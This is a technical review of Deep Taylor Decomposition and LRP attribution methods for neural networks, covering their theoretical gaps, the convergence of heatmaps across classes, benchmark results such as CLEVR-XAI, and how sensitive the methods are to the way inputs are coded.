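DTD's propagation rules are exact for a single layer of ReLU neurons that feeds a sum. In a deeper network, they also depend on the assumption that each neuron's factor cₖ is constant. Sixt and Landgraf examined whether Taylor's theorem supports this extension. They had a practical reason to doubt it because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had found in *When Explanations Lie* that attributions from DTD and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers.

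One more neuron in the running example is enough to show the problem. The patient's ratings are still x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, but the output is now

k = max(0, h₁ − h₂) = 3.

Only h₁ excites k, so the z+ rule assigns h₁ all 3 units of relevance. This is split equally between the two features, so each receives 1.5. Yet raising x₁ from 1 to 2 would lower the output from 3 to 2.

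### Linear regions and depth

As long as the reference point x̃ lies in the same linear region as the input x, the first-order expansion

f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃) · (x − x̃)

is exact for a ReLU network. Outside that region, the slope at x̃ may have nothing to do with the slope at x, and nothing limits the error.

The choice of root can cause a large error even when a function has only one input. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a network, due to Telgarsky, in which every layer computes a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Two such layers produce two narrower triangles, and at x = 0.2 the output is 0.8. Expanding at the root x̃ = 0, which is on the same linear piece as x, correctly gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Expanding at another root, x̃ = 1, where the slope is −4,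 gives −4 × (0.2 − 1) = 3.2, four times the actual output.

Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers give 1,024 pieces, each less than a thousandth of the input range wide, and a valid reference point has to lie within that distance of the input. This worst case requires carefully chosen weights, and an ordinary network may have far fewer pieces. Sixt and Landgraf nevertheless consider small pieces the more general problem behind the difficulties that led Montavon and colleagues to give up expanding the whole network at once.

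### Many small expansions do not enlarge the region

DTD was supposed to avoid those difficulties by expanding one layer at a time. Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that this does not give the root points any more room. Let a be the activations entering some layer, R their relevances, and g the rest of the network from that layer up to the explained output. Then

N_R(a) ⊆ N_g(a),

where N stands for the linear region around a. The proof works down from the output. At the top, the relevance is the output itself, so the two regions coincide. Each step down adds a layer, which can introduce new boundaries but cannot remove the old ones.

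The proposition treats all the relevances of a layer together, whereas DTD gives each neuron its own root, so the objection is weaker for shallow networks. In the original example, without k, the w² root of h₁ is (−0.6, 1.2). This root lies outside the patient's linear region for the whole network, because h₂ is off there. The expansion of h₁ is still exact, since h₁ by itself is linear all the way to its root.

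Adding k removes this protection. The relevance that h₁ receives under z+ is now h₁ − h₂, which has slopes of −1 and 2 at the patient's ratings but 2 and 1 at the root, where h₂ is inactive. Expanding it at the root would distribute 2 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4, although h₁ has a relevance of only 3. The propagation rules pass on exactly 3 only because they replace h₁ − h₂ with 0.75 × h₁, in which the factor is constant. Sixt and Landgraf argue that such a factor can be constant only within a linear region, and that DTD does not ensure that the root points lie in that region.

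They checked this on an untrained network with ten input features and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues had required. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the gradient at each one with the gradient at the input. Their relevances matched those of Captum, a widely used software library, to within 0.00000001.

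If every root point were in the right region, all the gradients would match. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, 38.7 percent did. LRP-0, w² and z+ also had gradients that did not match. For 13.85 percent of the LRP-γ root points, the network output was the same as for the original input, so comparing the two points could not explain the output.

The check was meant to refute a guarantee, and one network is enough for that, but not for estimating how often DTD goes wrong in trained networks. The percentage also does not measure the size of any error. It could make DTD look more reliable than it is, because two points can have equal gradients and still lie in different regions, or less reliable, because the w² root of h₁ in the original example would fail the same comparison even though its expansion is exact.

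### Fixed root points lead back to the gradient

The second proposition concerns root points that stay put when the input moves slightly. In that case DTD's relevances are

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. With the origin as the root point and no relevance there, this is gradient × input. The equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input is therefore one instance of a more general result.

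When the root points are fixed, each layer's relevance changes with the input only through the network's slopes. By the chain rule, multiplying these slopes together gives the gradient of the whole network. Suppose the root for k is fixed at h₁ = h₂ = 1 and the root for the hidden neurons is fixed at x = (0, 0). The relevance of h₁ is then h₁ − 1, and that of h₂ is 1 − h₂. The slopes of these relevances with respect to x₁ are 2 and −3, so x₁ receives 1 × (2 − 3) = −1. Their slopes with respect to x₂ are both 1, so x₂ receives 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Gradient × input gives the same shares, (−1, 4).

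Sixt and Landgraf point out that fixing one root point per linear region would be sensible, since it requires searching each region only once. But it defeats the purpose of DTD, which was to find something more stable than the gradient.

### Moving root points can justify any result

The z+, w² and zB rules let the root point depend on the input. The third proposition shows that this dependence affects the attribution one layer further down. Suppose neuron i has the relevance Rᵢ = sᵢ(aᵢ − ãᵢ), where aᵢ is its activation, ãᵢ its value at the root point and sᵢ the slope. The next expansion needs the derivative of this relevance with respect to every activation aₘ in the layer,

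∂Rᵢ/∂aₘ = sᵢ(δᵢₘ − ∂ãᵢ/∂aₘ),

where δᵢₘ is 1 if i and m are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. The network determines the slope. The last term describes how the root point moves, and the theory leaves that open.

In the example, any point with h₁ = h₂ = r is a root of k. The four ways of choosing r in the table all give r = 1 for this patient, so the root is (1, 1), h₁ receives a relevance of 3, and h₂ receives no relevance to pass on. The four ways differ only in where the root would be for a slightly different patient. In each case, the relevance of h₁ is h₁ − r, expanded at x = (0, 0).

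| Choice of r | Relevance of h₁ as a function of x | Shares of (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ | −x₁ + 2x₂ | (−1, 4) |
| h₁/4 | 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 0.4h₁ − 0.6h₂ | 3x₁ | (3, 0) |
| 0.1h₁ + 0.6h₂ | 1.5x₂ | (0, 3) |

The z+ rule's own search path gives the first choice. The second reproduces the shares that z+ gives in practice, with the constant factor. The last two serve only to assign all the relevance to one symptom or the other. All four conserve relevance and use valid roots, so the theory gives no reason to reject any of them.

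This is why Sixt and Landgraf call DTD under-constrained. Sixt (2024) repeats in a doctoral thesis that DTD is either under-constrained or the same as gradient × input. One response is to learn the root points from data, as the later method PatternAttribution does, but this adds a criterion that doesn't come from Taylor's theorem.

### Smooth activations bring in higher derivatives

The kinks in ReLU networks restrict root points to particular linear regions. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), would remove this restriction but introduce higher-order derivatives, as the fourth proposition describes. A layer's relevance contains a slope, which the next expansion down has to differentiate. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the slope is constant, so its derivative is zero. With softplus the slope varies, so each layer raises the order of the derivatives,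 up to order n in a network with n layers. Sixt and Landgraf say that it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave.

Keeping more terms of each Taylor expansion is not an easy solution either, because the higher-order terms combine several neurons, as *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) notes.

The same problem affects transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they also contain steps that are not piecewise linear. In practice, people choose slopes that give the property they want. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, they typically treat the slope of an activation function as 1 to preserve conservation. For layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations by their variance, a common workaround is to treat the variance as constant.

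### Judging the rules without the derivation

These methods can be defended even if the Taylor derivation is invalid, because a propagation rule's properties follow from its formula, wherever the root points are. Examples are the conservation and positivity of z+ and the noise reduction of LRP-ε.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) works out which effects each method credits to which input. Under DTD's z+ rule, an input that excites a neuron receives its own effect, part of its joint effects with other inputs, and part of the effects that belong entirely to inhibiting inputs. The inhibiting inputs receive zero. For h₂, x₁ receives its own 3 and the −2 from x₂, for a total of 1. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies the range of values that LRP can produce and how its averages converge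 as the number of samples grows.

Defenders can also use the second proposition to support the method. If applying Taylor's theorem strictly leads back to the gradient, and the gradient of a deep network is mostly noise, then leaving the linear region may be what makes an explanation useful. As for the third proposition, nobody designs a root point to get a particular answer for a particular patient. Software offers a handful of rules, and users can choose one before they see any results.

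This is a good defence of the rules, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the derivation makes them trustworthy. Conservation and positivity are weak conditions, since even giving every feature an equal share satisfies them. Users also have considerable freedom in choosing the rules. Sixt and Landgraf cite a 2019 overview in which Montavon and colleagues advise users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. Following this advice may help in presenting results, but it doesn't test whether an explanation matches the model.

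A rule's theoretical basis is also a poor guide to its performance. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared LRP rules on synthetic networks in which the nodes that determined the answer were known. When those nodes formed a hub, a pathway or a cascade, the models classified every test case correctly. LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked a correct node first and placed about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on the correct nodes. The αβ and z+ rules did so only about 60 to 64 percent of the time, and placed about 55 to 67 percent of the relevance correctly. Thus z+, the rule that the original derivation gives for hidden layers, did worse than two rules that are not part of that derivation. All the rules had trouble when the signal was sparse.

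Even so, the derivation is still well regarded. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, describes LRP as supported by "principled theoretical procedures", and Xiong, Schnake and colleagues still appealed to first-order DTD in 2026. For high-stakes uses such as medical decisions, Sixt and Landgraf recommend combining several explanation methods with various metrics and user tests.

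### The comparison with Shapley values

Shapley values have the kind of foundation that DTD lacks. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. To apply them to a model, one starts from a baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders.

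This formula is the only way of dividing the output that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change in the output. Features that always have the same effect must receive equal shares, and a feature that never affects the output must receive nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its shares must be the sums of theirs. Sixt and Landgraf note that no comparable set of axioms uniquely determines DTD.

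With zero for both symptoms as the baseline, the output in the example with k is 0 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone and 3 with both. Averaging each symptom's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives 0.5 to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂. The z+ rule gives 1.5 to each, and gradient × input gives −1 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

DTD can also violate the condition that features without any effect receive no relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, states that LRP satisfies conservation by construction but may give relevance to an irrelevant input under certain rules. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron that copies x₁ and two that copy x₂, and its output adds the x₁ neuron and one x₂ neuron, then subtracts the other x₂ neuron. The output always equals x₁, which is 1 for this patient. The z+ rule ignores the subtraction and splits this output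 in proportion to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so x₂ receives two thirds of the relevance even though it cannot change the output. If the network passed x₁ straight to the output, x₁ would receive all the relevance. The attribution therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

Shapley values are unique only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, and a different baseline gives different shares. Calculating them exactly also requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which is about 8.6 billion combinations for 33 features. With many features, people therefore estimate the values by sampling. Sixt and Landgraf note that the sampling often assumes the features are independent, but a patient's pulse and temperature, for example, are not. DTD still needs only one pass back through the network when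 there are many features.

### Depth matters here, the number of features does not

Sixt and Landgraf's propositions hold for any number of input features. The triangle function has one, the patient example has two and the numerical check used ten. The objections apply only when the model has several layers and the root points can be chosen freely, so they are as strong a reason to reject DTD for a model with two features as for an equally deep model with a thousand.

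Depth affects the number of linear regions along a straight line from an input to a root point more than the number of input features does. The weighted sum in a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate along this line, so the neuron can switch on or off at most once. Ten first-layer neurons therefore create at most ten boundaries, whether the model has ten input features or ten thousand. Neurons in later layers receive signals whose rate of change varies along the line, so they can switch on and off repeatedly. This is how the triangle network doubles its number of linear pieces with each layer.

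The number of features can still have an indirect effect, because models with more input features often have wider layers, and more neurons can create more boundaries. A difference between a small model and a large one can be attributed to the number of features only if both models have the same depth and width.

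## Tests on trained image networks

Researchers have also tested DTD on trained networks. They mostly used networks that process images, because a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its relevance, lets people see which object it highlights.

### Paired digits

Montavon and colleagues first trained a network with a single hidden layer to detect handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Each of these digits appeared beside a distractor, a digit from 4 to 9, in an image of 28 × 56 pixels. The network therefore had 1,568 input features, 400 hidden neurons and one output. Its target score was 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. A good heatmap should highlight the digit to be detected and leave the distractor mostly blank.

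All the compared methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also put a considerable amount on the image border, which contains no information. Expanding the whole function at the nearest root highlighted relevant pixels but missed parts of the digit. The w² heatmaps were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digit, while the zB heatmaps were blurred but complete and well aligned.

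Two plots for each method tested consistency. A scatter plot compared the network's output with the sum of the pixel relevances, so a conservative method would put every image on the diagonal. A histogram showed how often positive and negative relevances occurred. DTD was fully conservative and positive, unlike the nearest-root expansion. These plots are a useful check on the software, but DTD's result was almost certain because Montavon and colleagues had already proved both properties for networks of this kind.

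They then repeated the experiment with a deeper network, in which two layers of 400 ReLU neurons were each followed by a layer of sums. Sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root expansion now gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps, while DTD's heatmaps looked much as before. The training-free relevance model conserved relevance exactly, and the min-max model nearly did. The two models' heatmaps were similar in quality, which suggests that training a min-max model is not worth the extra work.

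### Photographs

For a more realistic test, Montavon and colleagues used CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They applied the zB rule in the first layer and z+ above it. They left out the nearest-root expansion because it required too much computation. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two, and mostly ignored the wood grain behind some matches. The heatmaps were less successful with overlapping sheep and with a scooter on a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background.

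Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye on a handful of images. A person can see that a heatmap covers the frog, but not whether the network used the frog. If a network recognised frogs by the pond around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the pond and look wrong. Montavon and colleagues also found that the heatmaps for the two networks were very similar, and concluded that the method worked regardless of architecture. But the heatmaps would also be similar if they depended mainly on the image rather than the network.

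*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) tested explanations by replacing patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the patches that each explanation ranked highest, and recording how quickly GoogLeNet's score fell. The score fell much faster with LRP's ranking than with sensitivity analysis's. LRP was therefore better at finding pixels that affected the prediction, although sensitivity analysis is a fairly weak baseline. The test depends only on the order of the patches, so it cannot show whether a patch with twice the relevance contributed twice as much.

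### Scrambling the later layers

In a randomisation test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compare the heatmaps before and after. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a heatmap that stays the same when that layer is randomised cannot faithfully explain the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test in 2018 and reported that guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass differently from LRP, failed it.

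Sixt and colleagues ran the test on DTD, LRP and several related methods, using 200 ImageNet images and the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured the similarity of two heatmaps with an index that equals 1 when the heatmaps are identical. For DTD and most of the related methods, the similarity stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below.

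They also left the network intact and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The similarity was again close to 1 for the methods that had failed the first test, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP gave nearly the same heatmap for two classes when an image contained objects from both.

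### Why the class disappears

Under the z+ rule, passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix. Each column lists how one upper neuron splits its relevance among the neurons below. The entries are never negative, and each column adds up to 1 if no bias receives relevance. Multiplying the output's relevance by each layer's matrix in turn produces the heatmap.

Suppose a network has outputs for "cat" and "dog", and relevance passes through three layers of connections to reach two pixels. The table tracks one unit of relevance from each output.

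| Connections | Splits used by the two upper neurons | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | – | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Top | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Middle | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| Bottom | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.671, 0.329) | (0.626, 0.374) |

In the middle step for "cat", for example, the calculation is 0.9 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.57, 0.43). The gap between the two explanations shrinks from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.15 and 0.045, because each step takes weighted averages of the same two splits, and these averages are closer together than the splits themselves.

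With enough layers, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The pattern of the heatmap is then fixed, and the upper layers can change only its overall scale. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes even that effect. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. (Two columns are orthogonal here if their neurons pass relevance to entirely different neurons below.) In simulations with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the product reached rank 1 to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

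Negative relevance can prevent the convergence. In the example with two symptoms, h₁ splits its relevance equally under both z+ and LRP-0. Under z+, h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₁. Under LRP-0, it passes three times that amount to x₁ and offsets the excess with negative relevance for x₂. Moving one unit of relevance from h₁ to h₂ therefore raises the share of x₁ by 0.5 under z+ and by 2.5 under LRP-0. These differences can grow over many layers, so LRP-0 remains sensitive to the class but also tends to be noisy. A little negative relevance is not enough, since the αβ rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisier.

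To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues repeatedly replaced the relevances of an upper layer with random numbers and passed them down. They then measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method they tested. The clear exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

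The convergence does not require many input features. Sixt and colleagues also tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels, and the median similarity for z+ was above 0.999999. How the neurons are connected matters more. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions, while convolutional layers converge more slowly because distant neurons share no inputs. If a fully connected network for patient data predicted both sepsis and heart failure, z+ might give nearly the same attribution for both, even with a few dozen input features.

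Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because most images in the standard datasets contain one object, so nobody needs to compare explanations for two classes, and because it is easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap. They add that the problem may not matter for some uses, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

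### The right object for any answer

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) objected to tests that alter the images or the network, because the altered system is no longer the one that needs explaining. They built a benchmark from computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects and questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depended on one object whose exact pixels they knew. They trained a Relation Network, which is designed to compare parts of an image, and it answered 98.2 percent of these questions correctly.

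The main measure was the share of a heatmap's total that fell on the target object. LRP had the highest average of the ten methods at 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient × input. The best LRP setting was the original DTD combination of z+ and zB, while LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly. The ranking of the methods was largely the same on a set of 100,000 more complex questions.

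The figure of 0.85 is optimistic, as are the other methods' scores, because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the benchmark itself. The best way of combining the three colour channels also generally involved squaring the relevances, which gives extra weight to the strongest pixels. The figure therefore does not mean that DTD assigned 85 percent of the output score to the target object.

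Arras and colleagues could not confirm that the convergence to rank 1 harmed the explanations, and suggested that it might matter only in networks with a very large number of layers, whereas theirs had 12. They also argued that one should expect similar heatmaps for different classes, because an image classifier detects the features of every object before its last layer picks a class. This may explain some of the similarity, but not why a heatmap would stay largely the same after convolutional layers are scrambled. The six-layer network is also evidence against the idea that the problem occurs only in very deep networks.

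Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.47 percent accuracy on the standard test, compared with 93.3 percent for Arras and colleagues. They made 1,000 z+ heatmaps for the correct answer. The heatmaps looked the same when Sixt and Landgraf explained a wrong answer from the same category, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", but highlighted other objects when they changed the question.

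Both groups' results are correct, because the question and the answer affect the heatmap in different ways. The Relation Network turns an image into an 8 × 8 grid of features, forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of grid cells and attaches an encoded version of the question to each pair. The question therefore changes the activations in all the fully connected layers that follow, and under z+ those activations determine how relevance splits. Cells that match the question receive more relevance, which the convolutional layers below pass on to nearby pixels, so it ends up on the right object. The answer being explained changes only where the relevance starts. In the table above, a new answer only replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), and that difference shrinks as relevance passes back through the layers, whereas a new question would change the splits.

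For a question about shape, it is reasonable for the heatmaps for "sphere" and "cube" to highlight the same object, since the evidence for either answer lies there. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "cube" for every sphere, the heatmap would not reflect the change. It shows where the network found its information, but not how the network used that information to reach its answer. CLEVR-XAI measures only location, so a method can do well on it without explaining the answer.

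### Composite rules

The usual fix is to use different rules in different parts of the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) recommended a composite that applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and an αβ rule, such as z+, in the convolutional layers. Because LRP-0 allows negative relevance, the relevance that reaches the convolutional layers still depends on the class. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, also tested a version that, in the lowest layers, divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

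The composite makes heatmaps sensitive to the class, and randomising the later layers of VGG-16 changes its heatmaps. But Sixt and colleagues found that the randomisation mainly changes their local brightness. Below the fully connected layers, z+ converges as before within each region of the image. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the upper layers can brighten or dim 64 regions of the heatmap but cannot change the details within them. The composite helps ResNet-50 even less. Its last convolutional layers have a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so a few 3 × 3 filters can connect most of the grid, and the heatmap still converges as a whole.

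*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* introduced another way to bring out the class, contrastive LRP, which subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. According to Sixt and colleagues, this also does not remove the convergence, since it only magnifies whatever small difference remains.

On CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues found that composites did no better than using z+ in every layer. Using LRP-ε in only the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower scores, and using it in all the fully connected layers gave consistently lower ones. This is to be expected, since the benchmark doesn't measure how well an attribution distinguishes between answers.

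Composite rules also depend on the network having convolutional layers. In a fully connected network for patient data, the composite would apply LRP-0 to every layer, which is the same as gradient × input if the network has no biases. A hospital therefore could not use this composite to solve the problem and still keep the advantages of z+.

### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods with a modified backward pass still often produce nearly identical heatmaps after researchers randomise the network's weights. It argues that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses and should not be read as scores for the inputs. This interpretation fits the CLEVR-XAI results well, but it abandons DTD's central claim that each relevance score is a share of the output. *Local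 Additive Feature Attribution* lists failure on sanity checks such as weight randomisation as the typical fault of modified backpropagation rules, and gives guided backpropagation as an example.

Researchers now often choose LRP rules by testing them rather than by deriving them. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune LRP for faithfulness (agreement with what the model uses), sensitivity and sparseness. It also subtracts a heatmap for all classes from the heatmap for one class, much as contrastive LRP does. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) evaluates attributions by masking highly ranked genes, and selects the most faithful combination of rules for each model architecture. After such selection, a good score on the same test is weaker evidence for the chosen rule, because the best of several candidates may have scored well by chance. The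 single-cell study reduces this risk by ranking the genes on separate sets of cells.

LRP variants can do very well on current tests. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which works on a network's elementary operations and so needs no special rules for each architecture. The method achieved state-of-the-art faithfulness with little computational overhead. But the same family of methods can also do badly. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) tested attributions for recordings of brain activity by removing the most relevant channels first. A single ranking made by combining gradient × input heatmaps from many recordings was only marginally better than a random one.

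Different tests can also favour different methods. *DeepFaith* (2025) compared its method with others on ten measures of faithfulness. In one medical imaging task, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, beat DeepFaith by 0.649 to 0.475 on one measure and lost by 0.018 to 0.217 on another. The older image tests also gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, but on CLEVR-XAI it put only 9 percent of its heatmap on the target object, compared with 58 percent for guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test.

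*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices in every test: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one and how to combine the results. It proves that three criteria can rank the same explanations in three different ways. A claim that an LRP variant is faithful therefore needs to specify the test, and the test should suit the purpose. For example, a doctor who wants to know why a model predicted sepsis rather than heart failure would need more than an explanation that scores well for locating the relevant measurements.

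## Experiments with shifted, rescaled and recoded inputs

The tests on image networks kept the pixel coding fixed. Other experiments change the numbers that represent an input and adjust the network so that every prediction stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argued in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that the attribution should then stay the same too, a requirement they called input invariance. Such recodings are routine with patient data. One hospital may record temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and a programmer may subtract the average pulse from every reading before training a model.

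### Shifts and changes of unit

The network with two symptoms shows which propagation rules depend on how the inputs are coded. For the patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden neurons are h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, and the output is 5. Suppose the hospital starts recording the first symptom as x₁ − 1, on a scale from −1 to 3, so this patient's value becomes 0. Adding 2 to the bias of h₁ and 3 to the bias of h₂ keeps the output the same for every patient.

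Under LRP-0, the share of x₁ drops from 5 to 0, because its contribution to each neuron is its weight times its value, and its value is now zero. The z+ rule also multiplies by the value, so the share of x₁ drops from 3 to 0. The biases receive the missing relevance. If LRP-0 leaves out the biases, x₂ receives all 5 instead. The w² rule splits relevance by the weights alone, so its shares do not change. The shares under the zB rule also stay the same, as long as the user changes the bounds for x₁ from 0 and 4 to −1 and 3. With the old bounds, x₁ would receive nothing.

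A change of unit affects different rules. Suppose the hospital multiplies the ratings of the second symptom by 10, and a programmer divides the network's weights for it by 10. Each weight times its value stays the same, so LRP-0 and z+ give the same shares, as does zB if the upper bound for x₂ is set to 40. But h₁ now has weights of 2 and 0.1, so under the w² rule it passes only 0.01/4.01 of its relevance to x₂, instead of a fifth. Dividing the ratings by 10 instead would give shares of about (0.24, 4.76), so under this rule the unit alone can determine which symptom gets more relevance.

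| Rule | Original coding | x₁ − 1 | 10 × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (5, 0) | (0, 0), biases 5 | (5, 0) |
| z+ | (3, 2) | (0, 2), biases 3 | (3, 2) |
| w² | (4.1, 0.9) | (4.1, 0.9) | (4.99, 0.01) |
| zB, with recoded bounds | (2.6, 2.4) | (2.6, 2.4) | (2.6, 2.4) |

LRP-0 and z+ are therefore sensitive to shifts, and w² is sensitive to changes of unit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves both changes, since it multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Standardising a feature also involves both, since it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Only zB is unaffected by either, because the user supplies each feature's minimum and maximum values.

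The z+ result is partly due to misuse of the rule, which is meant for inputs that are never negative. After the shift, a patient without the first symptom has a value of −1. The problem is also confined to the first layer, because h₁ and h₂ have the same values in every coding, so the rules above them give the same results.

### The same digit network with two codings

Kindermans and colleagues tested an input shift on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. They trained it on images in which black is 0 and white is 1, then constructed a second network with the same weights for images with values from −1 to 0. To cancel the shift, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w · m, where w is the neuron's weight vector and m is the image added to every input. Both networks classified 98.3 percent of the digits correctly, and their predictions were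 identical.

DTD with its root at zero (LRP-0) produced different heatmaps for the two networks. In the second coding, zero means white, so the fully white strokes of a digit cannot receive relevance, while the black background can. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also failed the test. The plain gradient passed. Integrated gradients also passed when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black changes with the coding.

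The shift can differ between pixels. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to match, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of zero-root DTD, gradient × input and both versions of integrated gradients. They then chose a shift to make the heatmaps show a hand-drawn cat. For gradient × input, the value a pixel needs is the desired relevance divided by the slope. In the network with two symptoms, the slope for x₁ is 5, so a relevance of −10 would require a value of −2. Subtracting 3 from every rating would turn this patient's 1 into −2. Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and the heatmaps of the same methods showed the cat.

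A cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to notice. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation would be much harder to notice in audio or language data, and the same is surely true of a table of laboratory values.

These experiments show a fault in the zero root rather than in DTD as a whole. Montavon and colleagues had used the zB rule for digit pixels, and its bounds can differ from pixel to pixel. A user could therefore recover the original heatmap by adding the checkerboard to both bounds, but would need to know how the inputs had been prepared.

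### Learning the root point from data

One version of DTD gave the same heatmaps in all these experiments. It takes its root point from PatternAttribution, which Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues developed in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) to learn root points from data. The method divides a neuron's input into a signal, which varies with the neuron's output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel out. The distractor is the root point, so only the signal receives relevance.

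In their simplest example, the first input is the quantity y that a model should detect plus a disturbance, and the second input is the disturbance alone. A linear model can recover y as x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). If y is 0.5 and the disturbance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2. LRP-0 attributes 2.5 to the first input and −2 to the second, while w² gives each of them 0.25. PatternAttribution first uses the training data to calculate how each input varies with the output,

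a = cov[x, y] / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of y. If the disturbance is unrelated to y, then a = (1, 0). The root is x − a·y = (2, 2), and each feature receives wᵢaᵢy, which is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

Adding a constant to an input does not change its covariance with the output, so a shift does not change the attribution. Multiplying an input by 10 multiplies its entry in the vector *a* by 10 but divides its weight by 10, so a change of unit has no effect either.

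For ReLU neurons, PatternAttribution calculates a from the inputs that activate the neuron:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])).

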